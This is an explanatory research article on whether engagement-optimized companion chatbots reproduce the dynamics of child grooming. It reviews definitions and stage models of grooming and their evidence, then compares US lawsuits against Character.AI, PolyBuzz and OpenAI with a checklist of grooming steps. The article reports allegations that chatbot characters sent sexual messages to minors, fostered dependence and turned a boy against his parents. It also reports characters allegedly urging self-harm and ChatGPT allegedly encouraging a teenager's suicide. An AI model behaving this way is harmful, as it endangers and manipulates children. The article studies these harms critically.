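# Do engagement-optimized companion chatbots reproduce the dynamics of grooming?

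## What are companion chatbots, and what counts as grooming?

A companion chatbot is designed for an ongoing friendly, romantic or role-play relationship with the user. Character.AI, Replika and Chai are well-known examples. Both adults and minors use them, and families in the United States have sued companies that make them, alleging that the chatbots won children's trust, drew them away from their parents and gradually introduced sexual talk. Researchers who study offenders call this sequence grooming when an adult carries it out. Whether the term fits a chatbot depends partly on how these products work and partly on how researchers define grooming, which is less settled than everyday use of the word suggests.

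### Companions, characters and assistants

Companion chatbots and general assistants such as ChatGPT both run on large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which lets it hold a conversation. The products built around these models differ. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool for finding things out and getting work done, while companion companies sell friendship, romance, emotional support or a cure for loneliness.

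Many companion platforms, such as Character.AI, let the user pick a character, meaning a named personality that the chatbot plays. Radina (2026), a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, lists friends, romantic partners, and anime and animal figures among the usual types. The company supplies some characters and other users write the rest. The writer typically gives the character a name, a temperament and perhaps an opening scene, and the model then generates its lines. What a child reads on such a platform can therefore depend on how the company tuned the model, how a stranger wrote the character, and what the child has typed. ChatGPT in its ordinary form doesn't use a character written by a stranger.

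Companion chatbots and general assistants overlap. Assistants now remember their users and adapt to them, much as companions do. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, argues that lawmakers gain nothing by separating companions from general chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that both share. Usage figures give that argument some support.

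### How many minors use them

Most minors who use chatbots use general assistants. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. ChatGPT was used by 59%, Google's Gemini by 23% and Meta AI by 20%. Character.ai, the only companion platform among the six products Pew asked about, was used by 9%, including 14% of teenagers in households with incomes below $75,000 and 7% of those in higher-income households. Because Pew didn't ask about other companion products, the 9% is closer to a minimum for companion use than an estimate of it.

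*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, did cover the whole category. It surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Of these, 78% had ever used an assistant (70% had used ChatGPT) and 8% had ever used a companion, which would be around 200,000 children nationwide. Character.AI again led the companions, with 5%. Only 4% of the children had used any companion in the previous four weeks. Companion use rose with age, from 6% of those aged 10 to 12 to 10% of teenagers. It was also higher among children with a diagnosed mental health condition (17%) and among sexually diverse teenagers (27%, of only 96 surveyed). Six of the eleven companion products the report names set a minimum age of 18 in their terms of use, and 2% of the children had used one of those six.

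These figures are probably undercounts. The children came from an opt-in online panel and reached the survey through a parent, and Herbert and colleagues think some may not have disclosed using companions. Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of those whose child had used a companion. So parents often don't know about companion use even before a chatbot character suggests keeping a secret.

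A newer American survey includes younger children but does not separate chatbots from companions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and found that 77% of teenagers and more than a third of nine-year-olds had used one or the other in their free time.

How children use chatbots matters more here than which products they use. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Pew survey, found that 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The Australian researchers asked about social uses such as hanging out, role-playing or flirting, and found that 43% of companion users had done at least one of these with a companion, compared with 28% of assistant users with an assistant. The companion figure is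 based on a small group. But about ten times as many children use assistants as companions, so more children chat socially with an assistant than with a companion. The lawsuits mostly concern companions, but the conditions for a personal relationship with a chatbot exist well outside that market.

### What researchers mean by grooming

Grooming is the process by which a person prepares a child, and often those around the child, for sexual abuse and for silence about it. This definition closely follows *Sexual grooming of children* (Craven, Brown and Gilchrist, 2006), a literature review that found that offenders also manipulate the adults around the child. They charm parents, make themselves useful to a school or club, and become insiders, so that adults leave them alone with children and doubt a child who later complains.

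The practice of grooming is much older than the word. Lanning, who began studying sex crimes for the FBI in 1973, recalls in *The Evolution of Grooming* (2018) that police then focused on strangers, who mostly got control of children by force or threats. From the late 1970s, detectives increasingly recognized cases in which the offender was an acquaintance from outside the family, often someone with a position in a youth organization, who relied on attention, affection, gifts and privileges. They called this seduction. The psychologist Nicholas Groth described the process in a 1979 book without calling it grooming. As far as Lanning can tell, Jon Conte was the first to use that word for it in print, in 1984. Lanning relies largely on memory, but Dietz (2018), in *Grooming and Seduction*, searched Google Scholar and found no professional use of the word in this sense from 1850 through 1983.

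"Grooming" has since almost completely replaced "seduction". Lanning treats the two as synonyms and still prefers "seduction" as the plainer term. A good reason to prefer "grooming" is that "seduction" can wrongly suggest that the child wanted the relationship and agreed to it. Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021), in *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, raise the same objection to an earlier comparison with adult courtship.

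Writers agree on the word "grooming" but not on what it means. Lanning notes that it has no single official definition in law, in mental health or in ordinary speech, and Elliott (2017), in *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming*, cites several writers who think this has made consistent legislation harder. One problem is that definitions are often too narrow. Two of the three that Craven and colleagues examined referred to "paedophiles", a clinical diagnosis that does not fit every offender who grooms. Winters and colleagues fault Craven and colleagues' own definition because it appears to require that the offender also groom other adults, which many but not all offenders do. A list of typical acts would not work as a definition either, because tactics vary with the offender, the child and the setting.

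Winters and colleagues instead propose defining grooming as a deceptive process that abusers use to make sexual contact with a minor easier while avoiding detection. Before the abuse, it may include choosing a victim, gaining access to the child and isolating them, building trust, and desensitization, which means gradual exposure to sexual talk or touch until it seems normal. Afterwards, it may include efforts to keep the child available and silent. They had face-to-face abuse in mind and based the definition on a stage model, which describes grooming as a set of steps, each with a function. How well the evidence supports such models is a separate question.

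A deeper difficulty is that most of the individual acts in grooming are harmless. Well-meaning adults also give children presents, play their games and listen to their troubles. Craven and colleagues concede that motive may be the only thing that separates a groomer's conduct from ordinary kindness, which is why people recognize grooming much more easily after the abuse than before it. Yet Winters and colleagues warn against defining grooming as a fully conscious plan, since some offenders may not admit their motives to themselves until late in the process. Researchers thus define grooming largely by its purpose, but they leave some doubt about how conscious that purpose must be, and they assume that the groomer is a person.

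Solicitation is simpler than grooming. It is a sexual request or sexual talk directed at a minor, and it may happen once, between strangers, with no relationship before or after. Jeglic and Winters (2023), in *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, complain that writers often use the two terms interchangeably. They cite a survey of 2,639 young American adults in which 22.5% reported online solicitation before the age of 18 and 5.4% reported online grooming. Part of the gap arises because the solicitation figure includes approaches from other young people, while the grooming figure covers only adults. Kaya and Erdem (2026), in *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, describe an analysis of real online conversations in which only some offenders built rapport first, while others turned to sex at once. When a chatbot produces sexual talk within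 minutes of meeting a supposed thirteen-year-old, its behavior is serious, but it is closer to solicitation than to grooming.

### Three readings of the question

The question of whether chatbots "reproduce the dynamics of grooming" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the chatbot says what groomers say (behavior). The second is whether the steps build on one another and respond to the child as they do in grooming (process). The third is whether anyone or anything is aiming at the result (purpose).

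The answers can differ, as in this invented example. A thirteen-year-old girl has talked to the same chatbot character every evening for a month. One night its reply suggests that they keep their friendship a secret from her parents.

The chatbot's line matches grooming as behavior. *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, a study of why adolescents do or don't tell anyone about online grooming, describes offenders who persuade a victim that the two of them share something unique and must protect it from other people. Such an offender could have written the chatbot's line, and a reader can see this from that one message.

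Grooming is a process, so identifying it takes more than one message. Suppose a chatbot character asks a girl to keep a secret. If the character is a spy and secrecy is written into the plot, every user gets much the same line in much the same scene, whatever she has typed, and nothing later depends on it. But the same line could appear just after the girl mentions that her mother has been asking about the app. She hesitates, and the next replies reassure her. A week later, the character brings up the secret again as proof that nobody at home understands her as well as it does. Only in this second case does the request work as a step in a process. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs the whole conversation in order, or better, several conversations in which a tester varies the child's answers and checks whether the chatbot's replies change with them.

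Even the second version doesn't show the purpose of the secrecy. A human groomer wants the secret kept so that abuse can start or continue undiscovered. The chatbot may only be reproducing a pattern that the model learned from romantic fiction. The character's author may have wanted a possessive personality, for drama or for worse reasons. Or the company may have tuned the model toward replies that bring users back, in which case the secret serves to increase return visits, even if nobody at the company thought about secrets. The transcript would look the same in each case, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the author's description of the character, records of how the company trained the model, and what its staff wrote to one another about the results.

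The purpose and process of grooming can also be present while the behavior still looks like kindness. A human offender may have that purpose from the start, yet spend the first weeks helping a child with homework and send no message that would trouble a parent who read it.

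## What do the stage models of grooming say, and how sound are they?

Stage models of grooming are meant to explain what the offender gains from each step, such as finding a child who lacks support or making discovery less likely. This includes steps that look harmless on their own, like weeks of homework help. Five models matter most here. They are based on very different material and differ on where grooming starts and stops, but they describe largely the same functions. Later researchers have mostly found that the steps don't come in a fixed order online.

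### Five models and how their authors built them

Much of the research on online grooming starts from O'Connell's *A typology of cybersexploitation and online grooming practices* (2003), for which undercover researchers posed online as young, isolated girls and observed how adults dealt with them. Elliott summarizes the resulting stages in *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming*. The offender first forms a friendship with the child and learns enough about the child's life to know what will appeal to them. Talk about home and school then turns the friendship into a relationship and builds trust. In the risk assessment stage, the offender works out whether a parent is likely to notice. In the exclusivity stage, the child learns to treat the bond as special and private, which gives them a reason to tell nobody. The offender then introduces sexual topics and watches how the child reacts.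 The last stage, damage limitation, is meant to keep the child silent. Elliott counts seven stages, while Black, Wollis and colleagues (2015), in *A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders*, list five, ending with the sexual stage.

Olson, Daggs and colleagues published a theory of "luring communication" in 2007, about men who abuse children they know but are not related to. Elliott describes it as a bottom-up qualitative analysis. It has four parts: gaining access to the child, a cycle of entrapment, the child's response to sexual acts, and continuing abuse. Deceptive trust, which is central to the cycle, lets the offender isolate the child, accustom the child to closeness and to sexual subjects, and present sexual contact as something good or healthy. Whether this works depends partly on how the child responds. Elliott objects that the theory does not explain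 how an offender wins that trust.

Elliott's own model is meant to supply that mechanism. Elliott analyzed no new conversations, but combined three existing models with control theory, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Two of the models came from O'Connell and from Olson and colleagues, and the third from the European Online Grooming Project, whose researchers had used police records, interviews and focus groups. A thermostat, the standard example of control theory, compares a room's temperature with the set temperature, switches the heating on if there is a gap, and compares again. On Elliott's account, an offender similarly monitors and adjusts four things: rapport, incentives (anything that makes the child want to go along, from gifts to approval), disinhibition (weakening the child's ability to object) and security (control over who might find out). Once all four seem high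 enough, the offender begins to reveal the sexual purpose in small amounts and checks the response to each. Aitken, Gaskell and Hodkinson point out in *Online Sexual Grooming* that the four earlier processes never stop, so the offender can repair the relationship after a bad reaction.

The offender can also change the threshold. Elliott allows for an offender who decides that little rapport is needed because a child already seems willing, so the model covers contacts that last minutes as well as ones that last years. But if offenders choose their own thresholds and may change them midway, almost any sequence of messages fits the model, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

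The researchers whose definition of grooming appeared earlier wanted something easier to apply. Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, collected 77 behaviors from the literature and asked 18 experts how relevant each one was. The 42 behaviors that at least 14 experts backed stayed in. They fall into the five stages that the definition also names:

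- Victim selection finds a child who is lonely, for example, or who gets little support from parents.
- Gaining access and isolation gives the offender time with the child away from protective adults.
- Trust development makes the child, and often the adults nearby, comfortable with the offender.
- Desensitization makes each new sexual step seem a small one.
- Maintenance, after the abuse, keeps the child available and silent, through affection and rewards as well as guilt or threats of rejection.

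This procedure establishes content validity, meaning that specialists agree the items belong to the concept. It can't show that offenders go through the stages in order, or that the 42 behaviors distinguish an offender from a devoted uncle. Like the definition, the model of Winters and colleagues is meant for in-person grooming, since some tactics, such as giving a child alcohol, are impossible online. As a result, it places the encouragement of secrets in the maintenance stage, after the abuse, whereas O'Connell places it before any sexual talk. O'Connell's placement suits online contact better, since a parent who reads the messages on the child's phone can end the contact at any point.

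The last of the five models, the "online grooming discourse model", comes from linguists. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues built it in 2016 from the chat logs of 24 convicted adults, according to *An investigation of the linguistic and deceptive characteristics of online grooming types* (Broome, Izura and Davies, 2024). Access is the first contact, and approach is the lead-up to a meeting offline. Everything else is entrapment, in which four processes run at the same time: building deceptive trust, isolating the child, testing whether the child will comply, and sexual talk. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues found trust-building language more often than any other kind. It also rose and fell with the other three processes, however quickly the adult brought up sex. On this account, the offender keeps building trust throughout the contact.

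Broome and colleagues doubt that the trust is always deceptive. They analyzed 57 chat logs with text-analysis software and concluded that the adults formed positive, authentic bonds with their targets, whether they mainly wanted intimacy or sex. But such software measures wording, and warm wording doesn't prove that the adults were sincere.

### Do the steps come in a fixed order?

Black and colleagues tested whether groomers follow O'Connell's stages in order. They randomly selected 44 transcripts from the website of Perverted-Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers pose as children in chat rooms. The men, all later convicted, believed they were talking to someone aged 12 to 15, and the contact lasted just under nine days on average. The researchers cut each transcript into five equal parts, one for each stage, and used a program to count the kinds of words expected in each stage.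 If the order held, friendship words would cluster in the first part and sexual words in the last.

The words linked to most stages did not follow the order in O'Connell's model. Friendship and relationship words were about equally common throughout, and sexual words were not concentrated at the end. Risk-assessment words were most frequent near the beginning, although O'Connell puts that stage third. Only exclusivity words roughly fit the model, as they were more common in the third and fourth parts than in the first.

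Black and a student also read all the transcripts and noted when each man first used a given tactic. Of the 39 who flattered the supposed child, 32 did so in the first fifth of the transcript. Sex came up early too. Of the 29 men who asked about it in the context of past relationships, 18 did so in the first fifth. Thirty-seven men asked about the parents' schedule, 15 of them in the first fifth. Secrecy was less common than one would expect from the stage models. Only 13 of the 44 men used the supposed closeness of the relationship to keep it secret, and none used threats to do so. Black and colleagues think anonymity made secrecy seem less urgent.

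The word count is a rough test. O'Connell never proposed that each stage fills a fifth of a conversation, and the word lists are imprecise, counting vocabulary about money and religion as relationship forming. Each new chat also opened with small talk, which spreads friendship words throughout the transcript. The results of the hand reading are harder to explain by such flaws. However, the model being tested was partly a simplification of O'Connell's account. According to Black and colleagues, O'Connell had accepted that offenders online might not all progress in the same way, and Elliott notes that O'Connell described some who went straight to sex.

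Better evidence comes from conversations with real children. *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* (Powell, Casey and Rouse, 2021) analyzes 38 chat logs from 2017 to 2019, supplied by two Australian police organizations. The victims were 36 girls and two boys, aged 13 to 15, and contact lasted from one to 174 days, with a median of 16. The researchers divided the men's messages into "moves", a linguist's term for stretches of text that each serve one purpose. Moves expressing a wish for sexual activity made up 35% of the total, compared with 10% for moves defining the relationship. Sexual talk often began early, sometimes at first contact, and Powell and colleagues call the progression of tactics haphazard.

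The men's moves were haphazard, but they did respond to the child's reactions. Their second most common kind of move, at 15%, was to manage resistance by apologizing, reassuring the child or applying pressure. More than half of these moves (273 of 490) came directly after sexual talk. This looks much like Elliott's feedback loop without the patient first phase. It also bears on the difference between behavior and process, because the men adapted to what the child wrote without following a sequence.

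The men differed greatly, and Powell and colleagues sorted them into three groups. The largest, with 20 men, wanted immediate gratification and averaged about three sessions with the child. Another 13 were more relaxed about where the interaction went and moved on if the child lost interest. The remaining five averaged 13 sessions, insisted on secrecy and made elaborate plans to meet. Those five most resemble the offender the stage models describe. *Online groomer typology scheme* (2021) likewise distinguishes groomers who work at rapport from opportunists who build very little of it.

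In an experiment reported in *The Relevance of Targets' Sexual Knowledge* (2023), two simple chatbots posed as 13-year-old girls in 23 teen chat rooms and replied only to adults who wrote first. Across 319 conversations, the adult brought up sex after an average of 16 minutes, and the whole exchange lasted an average of 38 minutes. Both personas claimed to have no sexual experience, but only one understood sexual questions. The odds that an adult would continue were about twice as high with that persona, and those conversations averaged 46 minutes instead of 32. The pace therefore depended on the supposed child's answers as well as on the adult. But the bots ran for only three hours at a time, so the experiment was unlikely to capture offenders who take weeks, and many of these exchanges are closer to solicitation than to grooming.

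Adolescents' own reports suggest that many cases of grooming include only some of the steps. In *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents*, Schittenhelm, Gámez-Guadix and Wachs (2026) asked 688 young people in Spain about five strategies used by adults whom they suspected of sexual intentions: deception, gifts, interest in the child's surroundings, sexual talk and aggression. In the first of two surveys, 207 reported at least one strategy, and about seven in ten of these reported only one or two. The researchers looked for types of victim who had experienced different mixes of strategies, but found only that some had experienced more strategies than others. The questionnaire didn't ask about order, and some of the contacts may have ended before they went any further. Still, a definition of grooming that required every step would exclude most of what these adolescents described.

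Publications still present grooming as an ordered list of stages despite these criticisms. Dolev-Cohen, Yosef and Meiselles (2024), in *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children*, describe five stages very close to O'Connell's, and Stop It Now's *The different stages of sexual communication with children*, advice for adults who want to avoid offending, also adapts them. An, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Integrated Solutions*, reviewed research published up to December 2025 and define online grooming as a staged process. However, they counted only five social-science articles in their review that examined the stages.

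The case against a fixed order of stages is strong for strangers who meet online, but weaker for someone the child already knows. Black and colleagues point out that an acquaintance can judge the risks before approaching the child, while a stranger online has to ask about them, which could explain why risk questions come so early in the transcripts they studied. Face-to-face grooming also leaves no complete record that a researcher could divide into fifths.

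### What decoys and convictions leave out

Apart from the Australian police logs, most of the transcripts in these studies come from conversations with adults who were pretending to be children. Lorenzo-Dus, Black, Aitken and Broome, each with colleagues, took their material from Perverted-Justice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. Aitken and colleagues, who found five themes in no consecutive order, studied only eight transcripts.

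Decoy transcripts probably understate how much pressure offenders use. The volunteer waits for an adult to make contact, plays along if the talk turns sexual, and agrees to a meeting so that police can make an arrest. Real children hesitate, change the subject, get frightened or stop answering. When reassurance failed with the Australian children, some men threatened to break off contact or to publish images they had already obtained. Powell and colleagues also cite work by Chiang and Grant, who found persuasion and extortion in 20 transcripts from one offender's real victims after an earlier study of decoy chats had found neither.

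O'Connell's researchers posed as isolated girls, so, as Elliott points out, their observations can't show whether offenders look for isolated children. Perverted-Justice volunteers waited in regional chat rooms, which were popular in the 1990s and early 2000s. According to Powell and colleagues, children now rarely use these rooms.

These collections, including the Australian logs, are also biased because they contain only conversations that turned sexual and led to the adult's conviction. They exclude friendly contacts that never turned sexual, so nobody can use them to calculate how often early friendliness leads to abuse. They also exclude offenders who were never caught. If patience and caution help offenders avoid arrest, the transcripts will make grooming look quicker and cruder than it is.

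### Early grooming and ordinary friendship

The missing friendly contacts matter because the first steps of grooming closely resemble them. *He Flattered Me* (Reneses, Riberas-Gutiérrez and Bueno-Guerra, 2024), which draws on interviews with 15 offenders, eight victims and 23 experts, notes that many grooming techniques fit the way adolescents ordinarily form friendships online. Young people often don't see these contacts as abuse. The paper cites a survey of 1,133 American students in which 65% of those who had chatted with adult strangers as minors reported sexual solicitation from them, yet did not mainly describe the interactions as negative or abusive.

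*Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors* (Jeglic, Winters and Johnson, 2022) examined which behaviors distinguish abusers from other adults. The researchers gave the 42-item list to 411 people who had experienced sexual abuse as children and a modified version to 502 who had not. They assigned each person in the comparison group a category of men (relatives, friends or acquaintances, or community figures such as coaches), and the person answered about the man in that category with whom they had had the most contact while growing up. Many behaviors differed between the groups. Those in the desensitization stage were the clearest warning signs, while attention and gifts were much weaker ones.

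The comparison has a flaw that is hard to avoid, because survivors answered knowing what the adult had gone on to do. Someone who knows the outcome may reinterpret an ordinary kindness as a tactic. The wording also reminded survivors of the outcome, since they chose reasons why the abuser might have selected them, while the others chose reasons why an adult had spent time with them.

Winters and colleagues explain that people who learn that a man abused a child tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. Experiments show how large this problem is. In one, described by Jeglic and colleagues, 525 students read short stories about an adult and a child. They rated the likelihood of abuse at about 30 out of 100 when the story contained grooming behaviors and about 20 when it did not. The difference was detectable, but even the higher rating falls well short of suspicion. In a follow-up,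 *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016), students read one of six stories. One contained no grooming, and the others showed behavior from one or all of the stages before the abuse. The ratings did not differ between the stories.

Jeglic and colleagues suggest looking beyond single acts. An ordinary behavior may become worrying if the adult repeats it unusually often or combines it with behaviors from other stages, as when an adult spends a great deal of time alone with a vulnerable child. This is plausible, but it was still largely a hypothesis when they proposed it, and applying it requires a long record of the adult's behavior, which parents and teachers seldom have.

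### A checklist for comparison

The functions described in the stage models have held up better than the sequence. The checklist below therefore keeps the functions but sets no order, and a case need not include every step. It separates secrecy from maintenance because online secrecy can matter long before any abuse. A step counts only if the conversation shows that it serves its function, and a single phrase is rarely enough to show that. All five models assume an offender with a goal. The last column gives an innocent counterpart for each step because one match proves little.

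| Step | Function for the offender | Innocent behavior it can resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Finds a child who is likely to respond and has little protection | Taking an interest in a lonely child |
| Access and isolation | Secures time with the child away from people who might step in | Coaching, babysitting or a private chat between friends |
| Trust | Makes the child welcome the contact and want it to continue | Compliments, shared hobbies, listening to troubles |
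| Secrecy and risk checking | Lowers the chance that anyone finds out | Keeping a friend's confidence, asking who is at home |
| Desensitization | Makes sexual talk or touch seem normal | Honest answers to a child's questions about sex |
| Maintenance | Keeps the child available and silent once abuse has begun | Affection, or making up after a quarrel |

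## Which steps of grooming do the lawsuits allege?

Plaintiffs suing companion chatbot companies repeatedly allege sexual talk and trust-building. They rarely allege requests for secrecy, and they seldom make clear what came first. Their complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, quote messages that real children received, which most grooming research lacks. Parents found these messages on their children's phones and accounts. No court has yet tested the allegations.

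### What the families and one state allege

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024). Garcia alleges that Sewell started using the app in April 2023, just after turning 14, and talked mostly with characters named after figures in *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, several characters took part in sexual role-play with him although he had mentioned his age, and one of them, Daenerys, also told him it loved him and wanted to be with him at any cost. Within about two months he was spending much more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the school basketball team. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for older devices to get back to the app.

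Two Texas families, represented by the same two legal groups, sued the same defendants in December 2024. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), the parents of J.F., an autistic boy, allege that he began using Character.AI at 15 without their knowledge. They had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's store until July 2024. In the months after he started using it, they say, he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and attacked his mother when she took his phone. She found the conversations in November 2023.

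J.F. had talked to at least seven characters. Much of what the complaint quotes is about his parents. Replies described the parents' rules as cruel and told him his family did not care about him. One treated killing parents as an understandable response to limits on screen time. Another character brought up self-harm. Sexual talk takes up much less of J.F.'s part of the complaint. It describes one character that made a sexual advance and continued after he objected.

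The other child in the Texas suit, B.R., was nine when a sixth grader at a youth group showed her the app. Her mother alleges that B.R. used it for almost two years and that it consistently exposed her to sexualized conversations, which led her to develop sexualized behavior too early. The complaint doesn't quote any of B.R.'s conversations.

In September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center filed three more suits. The best known concerns Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, who began using Character.AI in August 2023 and died by suicide that November. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) quotes messages from her parents' complaint in which characters declared that they loved her, suggested becoming more than friends and offered to listen whenever she needed it. Her parents allege that she also received graphic sexual messages, and that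 these continued after she told the character to stop. They say she became dependent on the app within weeks and grew distant from her family.

Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) summarizes the other two suits. A 15-year-old in New York, called Nina in the suit, allegedly engaged in sexually explicit role-play with characters and withdrew from her family and friends. After her mother blocked the app, she attempted suicide and wrote in a note that the chatbots had made her feel loved. T.S., a 13-year-old in Colorado, allegedly had obscene conversations with characters although her parents vetted every app she asked for.

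Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026), retells the Setzer and Peralta cases. The state's own examples were redacted until October, when the attorney general shared redacted passages with Reuters. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly urged users to starve or injure themselves. The state says some of the users were children but does not give ages for the individual examples. None of Oberoi's examples is sexual, and several replies are openly insulting, which is nearly the opposite of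 how a groomer wins trust.

A different law firm filed the newest suit, over a different companion app, in the first days of December 2026. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a California mother is suing Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of PolyBuzz. She alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, although the girl's YouTube account was associated with a child under 13. The Google Play store rated PolyBuzz 17 and up, but the girl allegedly could still download it. Early in the chats she indicated that she was under 13. The character posed as a classmate and allegedly sent her explicit sexual messages.

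*Raine v. OpenAI*, by contrast, concerns a general assistant, and its central allegation is not sexual. A California couple sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The allegation is as grave as any in the other suits, but encouraging suicide is not in itself a step of grooming, which prepares a child for sexual abuse. The same is true of the self-harm messages in the Texas and Kentucky complaints.

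### How the companies answered, and where the cases stand

Character.AI has mostly responded in public by pointing to its safety program. The Star reports that after the Peralta suit, a spokesperson said the company was saddened by Juliana's death, invests "tremendous resources" in safety, and has features designed for minors. Google has stressed its distance from the product. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a Google spokesman as saying that user safety is a top concern, and notes that Google does not own Character.AI, though it reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire the founders and license the company's technology. OpenAI said that it had trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, and acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations.

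The defendants in Garcia's case mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that Character.AI was not a "product" subject to product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), dismissed part of the case but allowed most of it to proceed, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

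In that ruling, the judge assumed that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true, as judges do at this stage of an American lawsuit, and asked only whether they would support a valid legal claim. The ruling is therefore not a finding that the chatbots abused Sewell. The judge heard no evidence about who wrote what, and the defendants did not yet have to give their version of the conversations.

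The allegations may never be tested in court. On January 7, 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including two teenagers' suicides, according to court documents reported on Law360's page for the Peralta case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Law360's page for the Texas suit, *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*, reports the same news.

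Kentucky filed its suit the next day, and the case was still open in October 2026. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, but the Kentucky Attorney General objects that a child can get around the restriction with a false birth date. Oberoi, a journalist, briefly tried the app in October 2026 and could not reproduce the behavior that the state describes, but that can't settle what the app did in 2025.

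The PolyBuzz suit, which has barely begun, alleges negligence, product liability and a violation of California's chatbot law. Neither company had commented by December 4, 2026. OpenAI faces the most litigation. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending suits against it in June.

### The cases against the checklist

The table below applies the checklist of grooming steps to eight sets of allegations. "Alleged" means that the plaintiffs say the chatbot sent messages that would carry out the step. "Unclear" means that they allege only a result, such as a child's withdrawal from the family, or describe messages that have another likely reading. "Absent" means that the filings and reports described above contain no such allegation. Sexual talk counts as desensitization only if the chatbot allegedly led up to it gradually, while the last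 column covers sexual talk of any kind.

| Case | Selection | Access and isolation | Trust | Secrecy and risk checking | Desensitization | Maintenance | Sexual talk, and who began it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Absent | Unclear | Alleged | Absent | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged; his mother says the characters, one excerpt shows both sides escalating |
| J.F., 15 | Absent | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged; the character, in the one exchange described |
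| B.R., 9 | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged; her mother says the app, no messages quoted |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Absent | Unclear | Alleged | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged; her mother says the characters |
| Nina, 15 | Absent | Unclear | Alleged | Absent | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged; her lawyers say the characters |
| T.S., 13 | Absent | Unclear | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent | Alleged; unclear |
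| Kentucky's own examples | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| PolyBuzz, girl of 9 | Unclear | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Alleged; unclear |

Sexual talk appears in seven of the eight rows and trust-building in four. Clear allegations of isolation, secrecy, desensitization and maintenance appear in one row each, and selection in none. The suits thus allege sexual talk and trust-building much more often than the whole process of grooming.

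Selection is missing from the lawsuits because the children came to the chatbots. The Florida and Texas complaints allege that the company targeted the children for marketing based on the state they lived in, but they do so in nearly identical sentences, in passages arguing that the court has jurisdiction over out-of-state companies. The advertisement in the PolyBuzz case comes closer to selection, since the mother's lawyer says that Google aimed it at the girl knowing she was a minor. But nothing in Barmann's account suggests that anyone chose the girl because she was lonely or poorly protected, which is what a groomer looks for.

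The cases differ most on isolation. J.F.'s parents can point to specific messages. When he wrote that they were overprotective "to a degree", a chatbot replied that they were "way too protective" and wouldn't let him grow up. After his mother forgot to buy a sharpener for his new drawing hobby, a character suggested that his parents wanted to take away all his joy. Another used Bible passages to argue that Christians are sexist and hypocritical, and J.F. later stopped going to church with his family. These messages weakened his ties to the people most likely to step in, as offenders do when they isolate a victim.

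In the other suits, the plaintiffs mostly describe a child who withdrew. Manipulation could cause this, but so could long hours on any absorbing app or a depression with other causes. In the clearest message in Sewell's case, the chatbot playing Daenerys asked him to stay faithful to her and turn away other women. The request is possessive and would be a warning sign in a real relationship, but it concerns romantic rivals, not his parents.

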